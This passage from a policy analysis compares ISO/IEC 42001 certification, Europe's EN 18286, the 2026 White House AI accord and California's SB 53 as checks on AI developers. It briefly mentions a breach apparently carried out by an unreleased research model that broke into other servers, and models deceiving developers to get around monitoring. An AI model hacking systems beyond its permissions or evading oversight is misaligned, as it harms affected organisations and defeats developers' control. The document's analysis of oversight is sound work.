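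Oracle gives the most detail, listing the services under each of its five management systems. A hospital that buys Oracle's clinical-trial software can see that the software falls under a different system from Oracle's generative AI service. Oracle also says it helped develop the standard. Menhinick and Faini (2026), in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers*, write that Oracle's customers "inherit key elements" of its management system. This may save customers some work, but they don't inherit the certificate. On its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page, AWS tells customers that they are not certified by association.

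### A covered product that runs on someone else's model

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook, is the clearest example of a product covered by a certificate. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced Copilot's first certificate. *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (Help Net Security) describes the next year's audit. By then, Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and offered Anthropic's Claude as an alternative.

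The audit covered how Microsoft manages its suppliers, and Microsoft reviews each model provider's security and privacy before using its models. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 within its own organisation, so Microsoft's certificate for Copilot can't cover that training. An employer that wants assurance about Copilot and GPT-5 needs to check the certification scopes of both Microsoft and OpenAI.

A certificate's scope can also change from year to year. Microsoft added Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants and agents, only at the 2026 audit. Before that, an employer using both Copilot and Copilot Studio had one product inside the certified system and one outside it. Microsoft's other certificate, which Microsoft (2025) announced that July, covers AI models on Azure and a security assistant. It doesn't list Azure's ordinary storage, where the Israeli military unit kept its recordings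 of phone calls.

It is less clear whether any of these certificates covers a developer's internal use of an unreleased model. This matters because most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI describes its certificate's scope as "consumer and business AI products and models", which on an ordinary reading would not include such a model.

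But OpenAI also says the system covers its role as an "AI producer", the ISO/IEC term for an organisation that develops AI, and development could include training and testing a research model. The public descriptions therefore leave unclear whether the certificate covers training or internal use, and they give customers no good reason to assume it does.

### Earlier practices beside the standard

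The next table compares six practices that companies had adopted on their own with what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. "Permitted" means the practice is one of several ways to meet a requirement. "Absent" means no requirement calls for the practice, though a company may adopt it anyway.

| Earlier practice | In the standard | What a certified company must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles, as at Google | Required, in the form of an AI policy | Adopt a policy, whose promises it chooses itself |
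| Sensitive-use review, as at Microsoft | Permitted | Assess the risks of its AI, with or without a special review for sensitive cases |
| Impact assessment, as at Microsoft | Required | Document effects on individuals, groups and societies |
| Capability thresholds, as at Anthropic and OpenAI | Permitted | Set its own criteria for acceptable risk, in any form |
| Outside board, as at Axon | Absent | Identify who has a stake in its AI, without giving them a vote or a seat |
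| Public reporting, as in the White House commitments | Absent | Consider controls on informing users and others, without publishing a general report |

A company can meet all the requirements in the table without telling the public anything. The two absent practices are the ones that gave outsiders a way to object. Axon's board members could resign publicly and explain why, and researchers could score the White House signatories because the companies had published some evidence.

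The requirement for a policy is also weaker than a published promise. Google removed its exclusions on weapons and surveillance less than seven weeks after it announced its certificate. The certificate covered Google Cloud's management system, while the exclusions applied to the whole company. Even a company-wide certificate would not have kept them in place, because the standard requires a company to have an AI policy and review it, and a review can end with a weaker one. In a post about an outside assessment of its AI governance, Google Cloud says that AI principles "should explicitly outline use cases that fall out of scope", though Google's own principles no longer include such a list.

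Anthropic had been certified for just over a year when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and CEPA still counted it as certified months later. The auditors had no reason to consider the promise if it was outside the certified system, and even if it was inside, Anthropic could change it as long as it followed its own procedure.

### Certified without a capability threshold

A frontier developer can get a certificate without setting any capability thresholds, which are central to a frontier safety framework. The main reason is that the standard, in the words of Google's page, "does not mandate specific AI controls". The same requirements have to suit every certified company, and a firm that ranks job applications does not need a rule about biological weapons.

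A frontier developer could pass an audit in the following way:

1. It lists "a user gets help making a pathogen" as a risk, and scores its likelihood and severity.
2. It chooses a control, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous conversations.
3. It tests the classifier, records the results, and gets management to accept the remaining risk.
4. It repeats the assessment whenever it updates the model.

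An auditor could check every step and find nothing wrong, even though the developer had never said in advance which capabilities would lead it to delay a release or stop training. At each update, the developer could look at the new model, add a filter and accept whatever risk remained.

Anthropic's announcement distinguishes the certificate from the company's own policies. It describes the certificate as building on earlier work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy, but doesn't say that Schellman checked whether Anthropic had complied with that policy.

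A company could put its thresholds inside its management system. Auditors could then confirm that it had run the promised tests on time and that the right person had approved the result. This outside check would be useful because OpenAI and Anthropic both interpret their own frameworks. But it would not have settled the argument over Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. An auditor can ask for a record of who changed a definition and why, but the standard offers no basis for deciding that the old definition was better.

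### What an outside audit adds

A company policy usually gives no outsider the right to check for breaches. Google published its AI principles for years, but nobody outside the company could see whether a particular product had gone through review. A certifier can ask for the record of that review and withhold the certificate if there isn't one.

Certification can therefore make a company's own rules more credible. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says the audit of Copilot gives customers additional assurance that Microsoft applies its Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote that standard and can change it, but an independent auditor now partly checks how employees follow it. Customers can read the certificate and audit report on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal, which gives them more information than outsiders got from Google's principles or AstraZeneca's private audit.

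The audit also leads companies to correct some ordinary failures. In 2021, people in parts of AstraZeneca did not know that the company's compliance document on AI existed. ISO/IEC 42001 requires people who work under a company's AI management system to know its AI policy, so a certifier who found that they didn't would record a nonconformity and require the company to correct it.

Certifiers also have their own rules. Schellman's *ISO business policy* describes an independent committee that safeguards its impartiality, a policy on suspending certificates, and a directory where anyone can look up a client's status. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body for certifiers, quotes the rules that before an audit begins, certifiers may only help to establish the scope and whether the client is ready. Axon's ethics board had no comparable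 protection, because Axon could replace it.

It is less clear how demanding the audits are. Copilot's 2026 audit recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, and AWS had no findings at its first surveillance audit. Both companies have large compliance departments and much practice with other ISO standards, so clean results are plausible, but outsiders couldn't distinguish them from the results of an easy audit.

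Microsoft had also streamlined its AI reviews since Copilot was first certified. It combined some steps, reserved senior oversight for higher-impact systems, and used AI agents to help with assessments, though people still made the final decisions. These changes may all be improvements, but the standard doesn't say how much review is enough, so an auditor would have little basis for objecting if a company just did less.

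### Whether certificates change conduct

Companies have held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates only since 2024, and too few hold one for a good before-and-after study. The best available evidence comes from ISO 9001 and its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not and following both groups. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. The effect on workplace safety was slight at best, and the total cost of injuries did not fall. The benefits were mostly to the business, as one would expect from a standard aimed at satisfying customers.

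Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in two papers published in 2005. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* examined more than 3,000 facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. It found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others did, even after accounting for each facility's past emissions and compliance record. Other research on ISO 14001 has found weaker effects or none.

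None of these studies assigned certificates at random. A company that seeks one may already have managers determined to improve, and matching it with a company of similar size in the same industry doesn't remove that difference. Even so, the results show that these certificates are sometimes more than paperwork.

The findings about US facilities carry over to AI only in part. The government collected data on what those facilities emitted and whether they broke the rules, so researchers could measure their conduct independently of the certificate. There is no equivalent for AI, so a researcher who wanted to know whether certified companies release safer models would have to rely largely on what those companies chose to report, or on incidents that became public.

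The pollution laws also set limits for the facilities. A management system is good at helping an organisation meet limits set by someone else, but AI companies often set their own. I expect certification to reduce failures such as skipped tests, forgotten reassessments and alerts that nobody is responsible for, and to have much less effect on whether a company trains a dangerous model.

Google's *Cloud QMS master certificate* (2026), an ISO 9001 certificate, includes a disclaimer that it is not meant to express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, because auditors examine only a sample. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also examine only a sample.

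### Why Europe wrote its own standard

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 alone doesn't satisfy this requirement. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compared Article 17 with the existing standards and found that none matched the article's list of obligations. For example, neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the required strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment (showing that a system meets the law before it goes on sale).

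ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the legislature has already decided much of this, and the provider needs procedures that make each high-risk system comply. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. A provider of this software with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could therefore have followed its own risk limits and still lack the procedure Article 17 requires for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

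CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap, at the European Commission's request. BSI says its structure follows Article 17, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has the usual structure of a management-system standard. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* abstract, EN 18286 is mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service.

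The draft of EN 18286 that went out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), dates from October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first standard published in support of the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal.

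That last step matters legally because a provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, described this as the aim when the draft came out. For EN 18286, the presumption concerns the quality management system and doesn't show that a particular product is accurate or fair. CEN and CENELEC are preparing related standards for other parts of the Act.

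Providers have some time to adapt because the EU has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, ISO/IEC 42001 as a credential that customers recognise worldwide and EN 18286 for the European market. It adds that large companies can afford the duplicated work, while small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

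EN 18286 supports the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. Developers of general-purpose models fall under separate rules, so the standard doesn't fill the gap on capability thresholds.

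## The September 2026 White House accord and California's SB 53

ISO/IEC 42001 gives an auditor no basis for demanding a capability threshold, and EN 18286 deals with other kinds of AI. Two American initiatives apply directly to frontier developers. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to add internal and external checks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework.

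### A short text drafted by a signatory

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Some accounts, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

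Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Sam Altman.

Zuckerberg was also the accord's main author, according to reports by Semafor and Politico that Stan (2026) relays in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both reports are based on unnamed sources. Zuckerberg reportedly discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and sent a draft to the other executives ahead of their lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support for the accord, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Companies that write their own obligations can make sure the terms are workable,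 but have little reason to make them demanding.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Both had joined the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments, and both have frontier safety frameworks. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited the problem that a careless competitor might carry on. The accord also does nothing about that problem, because all six signatories are American.

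### Four layers of checks

Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
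2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

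The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

This arrangement closely resembles how large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The accord copies those roles but not the rules that govern them in finance, where accounting standards define correct accounts, the law restricts what else an auditor may sell to a client, and a regulator inspects the auditors.

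The four layers still address weaknesses in company practice. Many frontier safety frameworks lacked provisions for internal audit, which the accord's internal team could supply. The board committee may matter more, because it hears directly from auditors and so gives warnings another way to reach the board. OpenAI's executives set aside a warning before the Hugging Face breach. Some committees will be less independent than others, though. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

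Little of this is new for some signatories. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already take some of these steps or had already promised them. OpenAI has had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside check of whether the company follows its own procedures.

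The four commitments include no capability threshold and no promise to delay a dangerous model, and every report they require goes to people inside the company. The 2023 commitments included a promise to publish reports on models, which let researchers score 16 companies. A signatory could meet all four of the new commitments while publishing almost nothing that outsiders could use to score it.

The accord has no penalties for noncompliance either. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had complied might still break the laws against misleading them.

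### The dates set in December

The September accord contained no deadlines. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 15 October a White House task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

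On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
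| Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. By New Year, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would also be informative. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding but said the meeting "adds heft" to it.

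Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so the two may sign a contract before anyone knows what the auditor will check. The board committee's meeting is due on the same day as the standards, so its first review of compliance may cover a new team, a newly hired auditor and rules that nobody has had time to follow. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet.

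The standards are also "internal". If each company writes its own, a company could meet the deadline with a standard that requires a halt to testing whenever a model reaches the internet without permission, or with one that requires only that an engineer record the event.

### What the auditor will be able to do

The outside auditor is the most important addition, and the published commitments leave most of the job undefined:

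- The auditor has to be independent, but there is no definition of independence. ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from advising a client on AI risk and then auditing the result. The accord has no matching rule, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.
- No minimum access goes with the job. An auditor might see internal logs, unreleased models and staff emails, or only the documents that the company prepares. METR's work for Anthropic has been subject to limits on both its time and what it could disclose.
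- There are no common criteria. "Whether the controls are working" could mean that a filter exists, that it blocks 90% of attacks, or that it blocks enough of them to keep the public safe.
- Stan points out that no date fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could hire a firm in December 2026 and still be waiting for its findings a year later.
- Nobody has promised to publish those findings.

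A developer could ask the firm that already audits it for ISO/IEC 42001 to do this work too. The firm would know the company, could start quickly, and would be used to strict rules on impartiality. But it would also be used to checking whether staff follow procedures, and it might not have people who can try to make a model escape from a test environment. A research group such as METR has those people but has less history of working under formal audit rules. The accord permits either choice, so two companies could both report hiring an auditor and get very different examinations.

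### The case for and against self-policing

The accord's defenders begin their case with how fast the technology changes. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including the development of better safety methods. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, gave qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the plan in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

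The accord's clearest advantage is speed. The companies agreed on a text within days and on deadlines about two months later. Meanwhile, Congress was at an impasse, and Duball reports that Johnson described an earlier House report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by technical progress.

Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. That is a reason to rely on companies for technical information, but a poor reason to let them judge themselves. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute already test frontier models, and the access they get often limits their work.

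Another professor at the same university, Robin Jia, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. His point about the race is the strongest objection. An auditor who finds a weak control gives the board a reason to delay a release, but under the accord the company still loses customers if its rivals don't delay.

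White House disapproval could serve as a penalty, since these companies need the government's goodwill. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This makes the White House a less convincing judge, though it does not show that the administration would excuse OpenAI.

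Those involved in the accord describe it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who called it only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg also called it a start. The text says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but it gives no date or event that would prompt this.

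### A standards authority run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body that could supply the rules the accord lacks. The companies have confirmed much less about it than the press has reported.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The article traced the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokers, and expected the AI industry to provide most of the funding.

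The rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to the press. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would set up the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises that report and later ones. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has described what it could do to a company that broke its rules. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

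The lack of government oversight weakens the comparison with FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation, but a firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join it. FINRA examines its members, fines them and can expel people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Under a voluntary authority with no government supervisor, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

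The authority could still help the accord by certifying auditors and setting a common test, which would settle several questions the December commitments left open. But the companies must hire auditors by 31 December, probably before the authority exists, so the first auditors will have to start without its certification or standards.

Smaller developers fear being shut out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Gomez has a commercial interest, and Cohere's safety framework came last in SaferAI's scoring, but the worry is reasonable. If the authority required a test that costs $20 million, a company with $100 billion in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up might have to abandon its model.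 Large customers could then refuse to buy from anyone without the authority's approval, which would make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice.

American law forbids FINRA to restrict competition unnecessarily, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject a rule that does. The planned authority would need substitutes for that protection, such as open membership, votes for small companies and outsiders, and tests that apply only to models above a certain level of capability. Limiting the tests this way would also exempt most start-ups. Antitrust law would still apply to the authority, but a lawsuit takes years.

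### How SB 53 works

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally requires the kind of frontier safety framework that companies had invented for themselves. Most of its obligations fall on "large frontier developers", which the law, as passed in 2025, defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

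Such a developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, reduces risk, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and handles dangers from models that only its own staff use. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

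The developer must also explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, which can include ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. A company might describe how it uses the risk assessments from its certified management system to make decisions about frontier models. But the law doesn't require certification or specify a standard that would be enough.

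Two further duties in SB 53 address failures that recur in the companies' records. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, when no such law applied. A large developer that materially changes its frontier framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google removed the weapons exclusions from its principles without marking the change, though SB 53 would not have covered them because they concerned the uses Google would accept rather than catastrophic risk.

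Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. If the developer releases a model without that test, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general would have a much weaker case if the framework had promised only to "consider" such tests. If the developer had deleted the promise a month before the release and published its reasons, it might have broken no rule.

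The law makes promises binding while they last, but it also gives companies a motive to promise less. A lawyer who reviews a draft framework will probably replace a precise commitment with a flexible one, because only the precise one creates a risk of being sued. The duty to publish works against this by letting critics compare companies, as SaferAI did. The $1 million penalty is less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026. A lawsuit by the state would harm a company more through publicity and the documents it might have to hand over than through the penalty itself.

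### The law's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in a bad policy if they act too soon or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design and disclose their own safeguards, and gives public bodies powers to check the companies' claims.

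The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law rather than a study of whether companies obeyed it. Singer and colleagues emphasise that early choices will shape how California manages these risks for years. Officials must decide which companies the law should cover, how to sort incident reports by urgency, and how detailed a framework must be. The level of detail is crucial because it is hard for a company to violate a vague framework.

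They also list what California still needs: more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a response to AI that automates AI research. The law's definitions leave a gap in reporting. A loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody, even though this kind of event led to the White House accord.

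Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step in regulating frontier AI, but think more should follow. It has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Several contributors to their analysis have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one author now works at Anthropic, another at the California emergency office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field and don't make the analysis wrong, but few people who understand these laws well are distant from the companies.

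Duball, citing Wired, describes a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself simply by saying its models acted on their own. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the plaintiffs had to base their claim on another law.

Those who want stricter rules, as Pascal does, can point out that SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, requires no independent audit and gives the state no power to block a release. Those who want fewer rules object that a developer could face fifty different state laws, and some members of Congress have tried to override state rules on AI. That objection has some merit, but it applies less to SB 53 than to many state laws because a company can publish one framework for the whole country. This may change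 as similar laws spread to New York and Illinois.

The accord and the law have different strengths, as the five questions used for the companies' own policies show:

| Question | White House accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides about a model? | The company, with reports to a board committee | The company |
| What triggers a review? | Monitoring during training and deployment, with no fixed events | Events in the company's framework, and each release of a new frontier model |
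| Can the reviewers stop a model? | The accord gives them no such power | No, though the state can seek penalties afterwards |
| Who outside can check? | An auditor whom the company hires | The public, from published documents, and the state |
| Who can change the rules? | The signatories | The legislature changes the law, and each company its own framework |

An auditor under the accord could see things that no published framework reveals, such as how staff responded to an alarm. SB 53 lets the state act when a developer breaks a promise. A legislature could easily combine the two by requiring an independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework, with rules on the auditor's access and a published summary. The accord's line about later laws leaves room for this. But a federal law based only on the accord's four commitments could leave oversight weaker than it is now if it also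 cancelled state laws such as SB 53.

### Europe's version of the same demand

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires signatories that develop the most capable models to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every provider of such models to assess and reduce serious risks. Following the code is one way to show compliance.

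Companies submit their European frameworks to a regulator, who can ask questions about them, but publish their Californian ones for the public, who can only read them. The European penalties are also far larger. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later, Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the White House accord.
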